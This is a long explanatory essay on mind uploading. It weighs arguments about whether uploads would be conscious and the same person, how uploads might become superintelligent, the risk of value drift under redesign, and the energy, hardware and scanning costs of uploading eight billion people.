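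No test of an upload's behaviour could settle this dispute, because both sides expect the same behaviour. *On the utility of toy models* recommends judging theories by how well they explain experience in healthy adults, where there is little doubt about what the person is experiencing. If integrated information theory clearly explained those experiences better than its rivals, that would be a strong reason not to upload anyone to ordinary chips. This objection should worry uploaders more than any other objection to conscious uploads, since it would apply even to a flawless emulation and concerns the machines they plan to use.

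### "Cells are not planks"

In February 2026 the biologist Johannes Jaeger gave a lecture in Vienna, which Flux published online as *The myth of mind uploading*. He argues that proponents of uploading describe the mind as an abstract pattern and then mistake that description for the mind itself.

In *The Cyborg Myth*, a fuller text of the lecture, Jaeger compares gradual replacement to the ship of Theseus, whose rotting planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A new plank can do the old one's job equally well because that job is fixed, but a neuron has no fixed job. Its behaviour depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it, and it constantly rebuilds itself. Jaeger concludes that nobody can list everything a neuron does, so nobody can know that a chip is equivalent.

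Jaeger disputes the assumption that surgeons could replace a neuron without changing the brain's functional organisation. Chalmers's principle would survive even if Jaeger were right because, as Chalmers wrote in 1995, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle if silicon couldn't do a neuron's work. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise points out that the laws of nature might allow only brain-like materials to have the necessary organisation, in which case functionalism would be true but uploading would still fail.

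Jaeger is right that neurons do much more than exchange spikes, but an upload doesn't have to reproduce everything a neuron could do. People stay conscious through fevers and a few drinks, which change how their neurons behave. Jaeger also cites the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen as concluding that no simulation can capture all the possible future behaviour of a living thing. But an upload could be conscious without following exactly the path the original would have taken. Jaeger adds that any interruption of a living system during the swaps would be lethal, yet people recover from surgery in which cooling silences the brain.

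Chalmers observes that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is over which of these consciousness resembles, so critics who accuse believers in uploading of confusing a model with the real thing are assuming the answer. Jaeger challenges believers to replace neurons with chips. That would be excellent evidence on whether chips can do the work of neurons, but the patient's reports still couldn't show whether any experience remained.

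### One scan, two endings

Now suppose that uploads are conscious. A man named Dave, borrowed from Chalmers, goes in for a scan. In one version the scanner leaves his brain unharmed, so he walks home while an upload with his memories wakes in a computer. In the other version the scanner destroys his brain, and only the upload wakes. The main views of identity give different answers:

| View | What it takes to survive | The scan spares Dave's brain | The scan destroys Dave's brain |
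|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or organism continues | Dave walks home, and the upload is someone new | Dave is dead |
| Psychological | Memories and mental states continue, linked by cause and effect | Both the man and the upload seem to qualify | Dave is the upload |
| Closest continuer | Some later being is the closest successor | Dave walks home | Dave is the upload |
| Parfit's | Psychological continuity matters, even without identity | Dave has what matters in both | Dave has what matters in the upload |

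The psychological view has a problem if Dave's brain survives. If the man and the upload are both Dave, they must also be the same person as each other. But by the evening the man may be cheerful and the upload frightened, which is hard to explain if they are one person.

Closest-continuer theorists avoid this by choosing one successor, but that makes the upload's identity depend on events elsewhere. Suppose the scanner was supposed to destroy Dave's brain but failed. On their view, the upload isn't Dave because his brain survived in another room, even though the upload is exactly as it would have been otherwise. The biological view avoids this problem, but it implies that Dave dies even if surgeons replace his brain so gradually that he never loses consciousness.

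The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a related case, in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both halves go on working. It is hard to say that either resulting person is identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. But having two successors doesn't seem as bad as having none. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation of psychological continuity, which he called relation R, and that it can hold between a person and more than one successor.

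This is easier to accept in theory than when you are the one being scanned. If technicians killed the original Dave an hour after the scan, relation R would connect him to the upload except for that last hour. On Parfit's view that might be a small loss, but Dave would probably disagree. Supporters of uploading are also divided about such cases. McKenzie and colleagues report that some regard each copy as a distinct person as soon as it branches off, so ending it would be a death. Others think deleting a copy could be permissible if its memories persist. Which of the two Daves would own the house is a separate legal question.

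### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

Chalmers gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic one starts with the scan that spares Dave's brain:

1. When the original Dave survives the scan, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave in that case, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain either.
3. So destructive uploading kills Dave.

The optimistic argument starts with gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain, about 860 million neurons, with equivalent circuits every month:

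1. Replacing 1% of Dave's brain doesn't turn him into someone else, so after 100 months the wholly artificial system is still Dave.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading. Surgeons could do the work in hours, minutes or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which it would start to kill him.
3. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

The pessimistic argument depends on the assumption that what happens to the old brain doesn't affect who the upload is, and the optimistic argument depends on the same assumption about the speed of replacement. Together, these harmless-looking assumptions lead to a contradiction, so at least one step in the arguments must be wrong.

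Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is Parfit's, that Dave survives in both successors if the scan leaves his brain intact. The pessimist's best reply is that the half-replaced brains matter because each passes Dave's identity on to the next, while an instant copy has no intermediate stages. Similarly, a ship can remain the same ship as its planks are replaced, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Another possibility is that survival comes in degrees, so that gradual replacement slowly kills Dave. Chalmers objects that the everyday replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too.

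He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, particularly if they stayed conscious throughout, and thinks the same could be true of gradually enhancing a mind. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this preference for gradual uploading.

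An old addition to the ship puzzle gives their side some support. As Jaeger recounts, Thomas Hobbes imagined someone restoring the discarded planks and building a second ship from them. Surgeons who kept Dave's removed neurons alive could, in principle, reassemble them into a working brain. There would then be two candidates for Dave again, so slow replacement doesn't escape the problem of duplicates. Slow replacement does preserve a continuous stream of consciousness, which is a good reason to prefer it if that stream is what people want to save. But it is much further from being possible than destructive scanning.

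### Is the "pattern" a soul by another name?

Transhumanists generally deny believing in immaterial souls, but the physicist Gubrud argues in an article for *The New Atlantis* that they reintroduce the idea whenever they talk about transferring a mind. Moravec, for example, described a person's essence as the pattern and process in their head and body, and the rest as "mere jelly". Gubrud thinks transhumanists use "pattern", "process" and "essence" as others use "soul", to mean the real person, as something that can leave the body. Without such a word, he argues, an uploader would have to say that a machine copies the brain and destroys the original.

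Gubrud also answers Moravec's claim that the patient would notice no difference. If a bomb destroyed all of someone's brain cells faster than signals could travel between them, that person would die without noticing anything, so noticing no difference does not show that the patient has survived.

That point is sound, and so is the complaint about "transfer", because only measurements leave the brain. But a pattern doesn't have to be supernatural to survive the loss of a particular copy, as a song survives the loss of any one recording. In reply to a reader, Gubrud says that a person is a single body that continues from birth to death. This is a form of the biological view, so uploaders who hold a psychological view can reject it without believing in souls.

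Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. People who think a person is a pattern have to accept this consequence. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as one concrete thing, so Goldwater thinks they are incompatible with uploading. Parfit's approach may avoid this conflict, since it doesn't require the successor to be identical to the original.

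In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang argues that if an upload is unconscious, its continued existence is pointless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The second claim depends on Wang's view that consciousness is bound to physical processes in one particular system and can't continue in another. A functionalist who accepts a psychological account of identity would reject this.

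### What do people who have thought about it believe?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters, in February and March 2025. They asked how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The 90% figure also covers any kind of computer, and is not evidence about whether an upload would be the same person.

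McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 brain preservation practitioners about whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that it was done optimally. Those with no interest in being preserved were asked to answer as someone they knew who had signed up. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards expecting revival with continuity of experience, including thirteen who mostly or fully expected it. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. The group was small, and its members' careers give them reasons to hope that emulation would be revival. In a separate survey of cryonicists that the team cites, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

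Philosophers are more divided about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Those with a psychological view of identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those with a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%. In a 2020 survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 40.1% chose death and 35.2% survival. The later survey covered a wider range of philosophers, so the reversal doesn't show that people changed their minds. Uploading should be harder to accept as survival than teletransportation, because an upload would not have a biological brain.

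Asking the uploads whether they had survived wouldn't help, because their opinions would be evidence only of accurate copying. One of the practitioners noted that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn what had happened.

### One volunteer or eight billion people

A volunteer who gets these questions wrong loses only their own life, and may have little to lose if they are already dying. The risk is different in kind when a society uploads everyone, because the same mistake could kill its whole population.

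Suppose there is a 10% chance that uploads feel nothing, and all eight billion people upload. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, the same as if everyone had an operation with an independent 10% risk of death. The operation would kill about that many people and leave 7.2 billion alive. But if the same theory of consciousness holds for everyone and they all use the same kind of computer, uploading has a 90% chance of losing nobody this way and a 10% chance of losing everybody. If everybody is lost, human experience ends and no one is left to recover from the mistake.

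There would also be no warning if uploads were not conscious. Surgeons can stop using an operation when the first patients die, but unconscious uploads would still say the procedure had worked and recommend it to others. Chalmers predicts that people whose friends had been partly uploaded would soon be convinced that the process preserved consciousness, and that any remaining belief that it kills people would come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He is probably right, but people would become just as confident if the process did kill people.

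A mistake about identity would cause a less complete loss than a mistake about consciousness. If uploads were conscious but were new people, billions would have died, but their successors would have their own lives and remember the ones that had ended. Whether that is a catastrophe or close to ordinary survival depends on whether Parfit is right that psychological continuity matters more than identity. Individuals can risk their own lives on an answer, but a government that uploaded everyone would be risking the lives of people who reject that answer.

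Keeping a large biological population would limit the damage from either mistake. But if uploading does work, waiting means that people will die of old age who could have been saved.

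## How could an uploaded mind become superintelligent?

A faithful upload would start out no more intelligent than the original person. Early writers proposed three ways to improve it: run it faster, run many cooperating copies of it, or change its design. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom later called the results speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter.

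Engineers could combine speed, copying and redesign, and extra speed or copies might help with the redesign. But only redesign would make an individual upload smarter in the everyday sense, since speed alone gives what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

### Yudkowsky's doublings

In November 1996, Hanson suggested on the Extropians list that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in the email *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that speed alone could overcome any such difficulty. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that once the researchers themselves run on computers, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. This is the same loop as in Worley's FAQ, except that the first doubling takes two years instead of one, so computer power would become infinite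 after four years.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and extends it to machines that also grow more intelligent. Suppose that every two subjective years produce a new generation of machines that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers accepts that physics would keep both speed and intelligence finite, but doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

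Hanson (1996) replied that computer power isn't smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown why doublings should follow subjective time. The second objection is serious, because this loop has the same weakness as Worley's. If each doubling needs k times as much thought as the last, all the doublings together take 4 ÷ (2 − k) years, which is eight years when k is 1.5 and 40 years when k is 1.9. There is no runaway once k reaches 2.

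Yudkowsky later moved away from the argument. In the 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster or slower computers would only change the time chips took to improve from eighteen months to about seventeen or nineteen. This suggests that computing speed wasn't the main limit on chip design, but it doesn't refute the 1996 argument, because those engineers would still think at human speed. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky also marked a web version of the argument "obsolete".

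In another reply in the same thread, Leitl (1996) complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. This complaint has held up better, because moving data is still one of the main obstacles to running a brain quickly.

### How fast could today's chips run a brain?

The neurons in an emulation send each other spikes, so the chips that run them have to stay synchronised. If every chip must synchronise after each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, an emulation running at N times real speed has 100 ÷ N microseconds for each step.

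Take a machine with 20,000 H100 chips, which is roughly what one detailed emulation would need for its memory. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons. A neuron with five compartments needs about 340 operations per step, and an H100 can do about 134 trillion suitable operations per second at 16-bit precision:

4.3 million × 340 ÷ 134 trillion per second ≈ 11 microseconds

| Speed | Time for each step | Time left after updating the neurons |
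|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | None |

In the time left over, the chips have to update synapses and exchange spikes. About five times real speed looks reachable, but with little margin. If all the arithmetic at real speed takes about 5,000 chips, as estimated earlier, 20,000 chips could reach only about four times real speed.

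Adding chips would shorten the calculations but not the time messages take to travel between chips. A message and its reply take about a microsecond to cross the network of a large machine. At 100 times real speed, that delay would use up all the time available for each step of the simulation.

No one has come close to even the lower speed. Researchers compare simulators by their real-time factor, which *Constructive community race* (2025) defines as the time a run takes divided by the time it simulates. A factor above one means the simulation runs slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report factors of 65 to 118.8 for the Fudan model of the whole brain, depending on how often its neurons fired, and 578 for a Japanese model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Five times real time is a factor of 0.2, so an upload at that speed would have to run about 325 to 600 times faster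 than the Fudan model while also simulating more complicated neurons.

Simulations of small neural networks already run much faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes neuroAIx, a simulator built from chips with reconfigurable circuits, which ran a 77,000-neuron model of a patch of cortex at 20 times real speed. The human brain has about 1.1 million times as many neurons, so the problem is maintaining that speed on a much larger machine.

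Better designs could overturn several of the assumptions behind the limit:

- **Constant synchronisation.** Spikes take time to travel along an axon. If no signal between two chips could arrive in less than a millisecond of brain time, they would need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps. *OACM* (2026) proposes an "optimistic" asynchronous scheme for large networks. In optimistic methods generally, each processor runs ahead without waiting and redoes its work if a late message shows that it guessed wrong.
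- **Separate memory.** Chips that store synapses right next to their processing circuits would waste less time fetching data. Such memory usually holds less, so a brain would need more chips.
- **Detailed neurons.** If one compartment per neuron turned out to be enough, the 11 microseconds would shrink considerably. Nobody knows whether a person would survive that simplification.

The hundredfold barrier comes from the way engineers build data centres today, and physics would allow much higher speeds. At a thousand times real speed, the setting Moravec imagined for his patient, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so signals could still cross a compact enough machine.

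An upload running at five times real speed could fit a 40-year career into eight years. That would be valuable, but it falls well short of what early writers had in mind. Vinge expected much faster mental simulation to make us as different from our past as humans are from other animals. A fast upload would also spend much of its time waiting. An hour's conversation with a biological colleague would feel like five hours, and chemical reactions would run no faster.

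### What could a million copies do?

On 22 November 2008, Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman each published an essay on what would happen after someone made a working upload. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both essays and the arguments they provoked. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a sudden, runaway increase in AI ability.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson imagines that the first team to build a sane, cooperative upload would then try to make it cheaper. The team would soon cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, but further savings would come slowly, from thousands of small improvements. Rivals would learn from leaks, so the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead, and Hanson doesn't predict a runaway by one project. Fast, plentiful uploads would speed up the whole economy, which would settle into a faster rate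 of growth.

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argues that the uploads could themselves do the research that makes uploads cheaper. Let s be the researcher-years already spent on improving the design, h the available hardware, and e the number of uploaded researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Better designs allow more uploaded researchers to run, and those researchers improve the designs again. Shulman starts from the point at which an upload costs less to run than a comparable employee. He reasons that a few thousand people would still have been making progress at that point, so a government that filled its server farms with millions of expert uploads should progress much faster. He concludes that diminishing returns would dominate if the hardware base were small, while a large one would cause an intelligence explosion.

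The equation doesn't quite support that. Suppose e grows in proportion to sᵖ. If p is 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. If p is 1/2, efficiency rises along a straight line, and ten times the hardware only makes the line steeper. A true runaway requires p to be greater than 1. Extra hardware could produce a large and rapid jump in all three cases, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on p, which nobody has measured. Raising e also adds researchers without making them smarter, and e must stop rising once everything the person can do without has been removed from the program.

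Shulman's argument relied on great speed as well as many copies. He asked Hanson to imagine studying a field for a hundred years in eight hours, and then splitting into a million copies. Fitting a century into eight hours would require running about 110,000 times faster than real time. At five times real time, the same study would take 20 years.

Copies would still have advantages. If one upload trained for a year, a million copies made afterward would all start with that training. They would share background knowledge and, at first, aims, so they would need little time to understand each other. They could also divide up work, such as checking a million possible designs.

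Much work doesn't divide so neatly. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even a million copies can finish it only about ten times sooner. They would also tend to make the same mistakes. If n people estimate something, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ² is the variance of one person's estimate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose ρ is 0.8 for copies of one upload and 0.2 for unrelated experts. Averaging the answers of a million copies would cut the variance by only 20%, while averaging those of ten unrelated experts would cut it by 72%. Copies could become more varied by studying different things, and Shulman expected a project to scan several experts. But a million copies of a physicist who has overlooked an idea may well all overlook it.

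The copies might not stay united either. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. Shulman replied that a project could keep its uploads in line by regularly returning them to saved states. That might work, but each reset would erase what a copy had learned since that state was saved.

Whether such a group would be superintelligent depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's early essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excluded companies and the scientific community because they aren't intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His later category of collective superintelligence could include a large, well-organised society of copies. Under either definition, each member would be only as intelligent as before. Someone who uploaded to understand what no human can would gain a very capable team, but would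 still depend on its explanations.

### Can anyone improve a brain they don't understand?

Chalmers asks whether each way of making human-level AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it a more accurate copy of the same brain but no more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that emulation can't lead to greater-than-human intelligence without another method to supplement it.

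Uploads might still become superintelligent. Chalmers allows that engineers might modify them to make them more intelligent, that fast uploads or large groups of them might speed up the search for better methods, and that researchers might learn how thinking works from emulations. In *Mind Uploading*, he says that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, and that one way to do so is to upload and then enhance the upload.

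Emulation is attractive because researchers might copy a brain without knowing what most of its circuits are for, but this lack of knowledge would also make the copy hard to improve. To add a feature, they would have to know which part does what and what else the change would break.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in the 2008 debate. He doubted that anyone could make uploads vastly cheaper without understanding the software well enough to write a new AI, and argued that anyone who could do it safely could also upgrade the uploads. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than necessary. He seems right about cost, because engineers removing unnecessary chemistry need only check that the upload still behaves as before. But they can't use that check to find new abilities, because a new ability changes the upload's behaviour.

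Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had been more hopeful about giving a mental ability more neurons. He expected this to make the ability faster and less effortful, and to let the mind perceive finer distinctions. Six billion people might know a trillion words between them, he wrote, and still learn less than a mind that had heard a hundred words and worked out the idea of a letter. He thought evolution had stopped enlarging the brain because extra neurons needed too much energy, a limit that wouldn't apply to an upload. He admitted that his evidence was partly personal observation and would be hard to prove. New neurons also need connections, which a child's brain forms over years under rules that brain emulation researchers don't yet know.

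Adding memory raises a similar problem. An upload could search a vast digital archive as a person searches the web, but to remember the contents as its own experience, it would need links between the archive and the neurons that already hold related memories.

Yudkowsky's essay also proposes new modules, such as a "codic cortex" for computer code. The visual cortex lets people see shapes without conscious calculation, and a codic cortex would let a programmer see a mistake in code as easily as a crooked picture. Yudkowsky described it for an AI that understood its own architecture, but an upload would start without that understanding. The module would also have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain in a form both could use.

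Merging minds would be harder still, because no neuron in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's. Recent copies of the same upload would be easier to combine. For a synapse that had strength w₀ when they separated and now has strengths w₁ and w₂, engineers could try

w = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) + (w₂ − w₀)

This adds together what each copy has learned. It might work if the copies had changed mostly different synapses. If both had changed the same ones, the result could be a memory that neither copy had.

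Uploads would at least let researchers experiment without a full theory. Suppose a change raises the average score on a test by one point, while scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of five points. Researchers would need about 400 runs with the change and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One machine running an upload at five times real speed could finish these 800 one-day trials in 160 days, restarting from the same morning each time, which is impossible with a living brain. Each trial would also be a day in somebody's life, and some supporters of uploading would regard deleting the copy afterwards as a death.

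Even successful changes might not lead to superintelligence. In arguing for an intelligence explosion, Good assumes that a smarter designer can make a correspondingly greater improvement. Chalmers considers what would happen if a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point. Uploads at that level would be comparable to very bright people.

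### Keeping an altered upload sane

In 1998, Yudkowsky suspected that if he could suddenly reprogram his neurons, he would accidentally cripple himself before getting very far. Ten years later, he worried that clever uploads who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way. Both fears are reasonable, since small chemical changes throughout a living brain can alter mood and character, and redesign would involve much larger changes.

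Altered values could be harder to notice than a loss of sanity, because the upload might be calm, capable and pleased with the change. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky predicted that human goals wouldn't last. He described them as an inconsistent system that evolution never designed for a changing mind, and thought that if an arbitrary goal faded at any stage, nothing would bring it back. He wrote that people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate were engaging in "wishful thinking". He didn't regret this, since he thought that more rational goals would take over. Others might want to keep their enjoyment of chocolate, and especially their love for their children.

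His argument shows that values could be fragile, but not that they must disappear. A mind that can rewrite itself can also choose to protect a value, and one that loves its children has a reason to protect that love. But it might fail to foresee what a change would do. Chalmers doubts that every ability would grow along with intelligence. A gain in design skill seems more likely to improve a mind's science than its happiness, and he thinks wisdom may correlate less well with measured intelligence than calculating ability does.

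Shulman suggested that earlier versions of an upload could test how each modification affected the next version's motives, and that the project could restore an old version if something went wrong. This is the best safeguard in the early literature, and it has no equivalent for a biological brain. But small errors can pass each check and add up. If every new version kept 99% of its predecessor's values, the hundredth would keep only about 37% of the original's. Comparing each version with the original would catch that drift, but the original might reject a change of mind because it wasn't clever enough to understand it.

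Testing would also be slow. Some changes in values might take a decade of experience to appear, and an upload running at five times real speed would take two years to live through a decade. A project that made 20 successive changes and watched each for ten subjective years would need 40 calendar years. Running several candidates side by side would help to choose between them but wouldn't shorten the sequence, so a project in a hurry would be tempted to skip the wait.

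### Would the superintelligence still be the same person?

The early writers disagreed about how much of the original person would remain if an upload became superintelligent without going mad.

Vinge thought that a mind that never grew would eventually repeat itself, so anyone who lived indefinitely would have to grow. He wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the person it used to be. He thought the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more, whereas Moravec expected individuality to wear away.

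Yudkowsky's 1998 essay describes a scenario called "The Archive", in which humans receive upgrades, but past some level of superintelligence "nothing remains of the old personality". If computing power is unlimited, each person's earlier selves can keep running as separate programs, from the present self up to the most intelligent version that still has a recognisable personality. Yudkowsky gave the scenario a low probability, but thought it was probably the most fun from a human point of view.

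In *Fun Theory* (2002), he considered whether a being that could see and rewrite every part of its own mind would run out of things to enjoy. He argued that it wouldn't, as long as it stayed emotionally involved in an endless supply of new problems. It could alter its emotions to do so, perhaps by attaching the pleasure of eating to an entirely new sense or by no longer finding its own low-level workings tedious. He saw no point in being "too faithful to the human mode of existence", and thought life would be no less meaningful for someone who was never afraid of snakes.

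In the essay, Yudkowsky didn't say whether the happy being at the end would be the person who began. He came closest when he asked whether someone who enters a simulated adventure with their memories of the outside world erased is still the same entity for the purposes of informed consent. He also conceded that the whole discussion was "rather shaky" because it assumed that part of the human mind's architecture would remain indefinitely.

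The psychological view of identity gives a more definite answer. It requires only that each stage of a person grows out of the one before in the right way, even if the person changes greatly. A 50-year-old has forgotten nearly everything they did at age four, wants different things and is far more capable, yet most people would say they are the same person. By that standard, someone could survive becoming superintelligent, especially if they made the changes slowly, understood them and wanted them. If an abrupt redesign replaced their memories and motives, the result would be more like a different person.

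On Parfit's view, the answer is a matter of degree. The direct connections he cared about, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an old intention, can become very weak over many changes, even if they are strong between each version and the next. A person might then have good reason to care about next year's version of themselves and much less reason to care about the superintelligence a thousand upgrades later.

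An archive of the old self wouldn't remove the problem. If the old self kept running beside the new one, both would have grown from the scanned person, but the old self would resemble that person far more. The version that most clearly preserved the person would therefore still have only human intelligence.

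## What would it take to upload eight billion people?

Nobody could upload eight billion people with today's machines. Running the uploads would take about two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and scanning the brains would cost tens of thousands of years of the world's output. Neither obstacle comes from the laws of physics, so the main questions are how far the technology can improve and what people would have to give up if it fell short.

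The estimates in this section assume a population of 8.2 billion, a world economy of $120 trillion a year, and total energy use of 20 terawatts (trillion watts), including fuel for heating and transport. They also assume that scanning works and that running one person at normal speed takes 20,000 H100 chips, the middle of the current range.

### Power for everyone

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so one upload would need

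20,000 × 700 watts = 14 megawatts

and everyone together would need

8.2 billion × 14 megawatts ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts

That is about 5,700 times the world's energy use. Data centres also have to power networks, cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that an AI data centre at its peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips. Including this equipment raises the figure to 34 megawatts per person, and the total to 1.6 times the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth intercepts.

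Heat would also be a problem. If fusion plants or solar satellites supplied the power, the chips alone would nearly double the heat that Earth has to radiate into space, warming the planet by roughly 45 °C.

The 14-megawatt figure may be too high, because it assumes every chip runs at full power, while the calculations would keep only about a quarter of them busy. If power fell in proportion, eight billion uploads would still need 1,400 times the world's energy use.

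El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers, has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one person or perhaps two. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million, which would also buy 20,000 H100s at the 2023 price of $30,000 each. At one machine per person, hardware for eight billion people would cost about 41,000 years of world output, and chips last about five years.

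By early 2026, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That is enough for about 750 people. The largest AI data centre in June 2025 had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, enough for 15 people.

### Scanning everyone

The cheapest scanning plan so far requires $3 billion to $4 billion of microscopes to scan one brain in a year. If the microscopes lasted long enough to scan four brains, the cost might fall to about $1 billion per brain. At $1 billion to $4 billion per brain, scanning all eight billion people would cost $8 × 10¹⁸ to $3 × 10¹⁹, or 68,000 to 270,000 years of world output. Schons expects an even higher cost, tens of billions of dollars per brain.

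Scanning eight billion people at a million a day would take 22 years. Since one scan takes about 16,000 microscope-years, that pace would require nearly six trillion microscopes, or about 700 for every person alive. Robots would have to prepare the tissue. If a technician spent 90 minutes on each of a brain's 1.2 million blocks, one brain would take about 900 working years, and preparing a million brains a day would require a workforce 40 times the world's population.

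About 62 million people die each year, or 1.4 billion over 22 years. If people were scanned in random order, the average wait would be 11 years, and around 700 million of those 1.4 billion would die before their turn. About 130 million babies are born each year, and scanning them at some point would use more than a third of the capacity.

A society would need far less equipment if it scanned people only at the end of their lives. That would take about 170,000 scans a day, a sixth of the capacity, and nobody would have to give up a healthy body. But the society would have to reach people before their brains deteriorated, and many people die without warning.

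### How far would costs have to fall?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. To match it, an upload would have to use 700,000 times less power than it would on H100s, which means halving the power about 19 times. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the measured rate of improvement. At that rate, the wait would be

ln(700,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 40 years

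Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, that would be the early 2060s. Some older measurements suggest that efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, so it would take about 52 years. At 20 watts each, everyone would need a total of 164 gigawatts. That is less than 1% of the world's energy use and about five times the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for the end of 2025.

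But 20 watts is a stricter target than necessary. The average person now accounts for about 2,400 watts, mostly for things an upload wouldn't need, such as heated rooms, transport and farm machinery. If each person were replaced by an upload that used 2,400 watts, the world's energy use would stay the same. That requires a 5,800-fold improvement, which would take about 26 years at the same rate.

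Hardware would also have to get much cheaper. Spread over five years, $600 million of chips per person costs $120 million a year, while world output per person is about $15,000 a year. Even if prices fell 8,000-fold, the hardware would use up all of world output. The number of chips depends on how much memory is needed, and memory has improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with a leading Japanese machine from 2004. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold in those 20 years, but memory grew only 540-fold.

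The cost of scans has fallen more slowly still. According to Schons, tracing each neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map and costs about $100 in recent projects on small animals, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. Suppose the world could afford $10,000 per scan, or 3% of its output for 22 years. At the historical pace, the price would take about 85 years to fall to that level from $1 billion, which nobody has reached yet. Automatic proofreading should speed this up, but better chips don't by themselves improve microscopes or chemical baths.

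### What physics allows

The efficiency trend may also stop early. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate that the present kind of chip can improve another 207-fold beyond the H100, which would take about 16 years at the current rate. The paper added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, using the smallest plausible voltages and sizes. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, but even a 1,000-fold gain would fall far short of 700,000-fold.

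A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would cut the power needed for each upload to about 68 kilowatts. Running all eight billion would then take 5.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, 28 times the world's energy use. Solar panels could supply that in principle, but they would cover about a tenth of the Earth's land.

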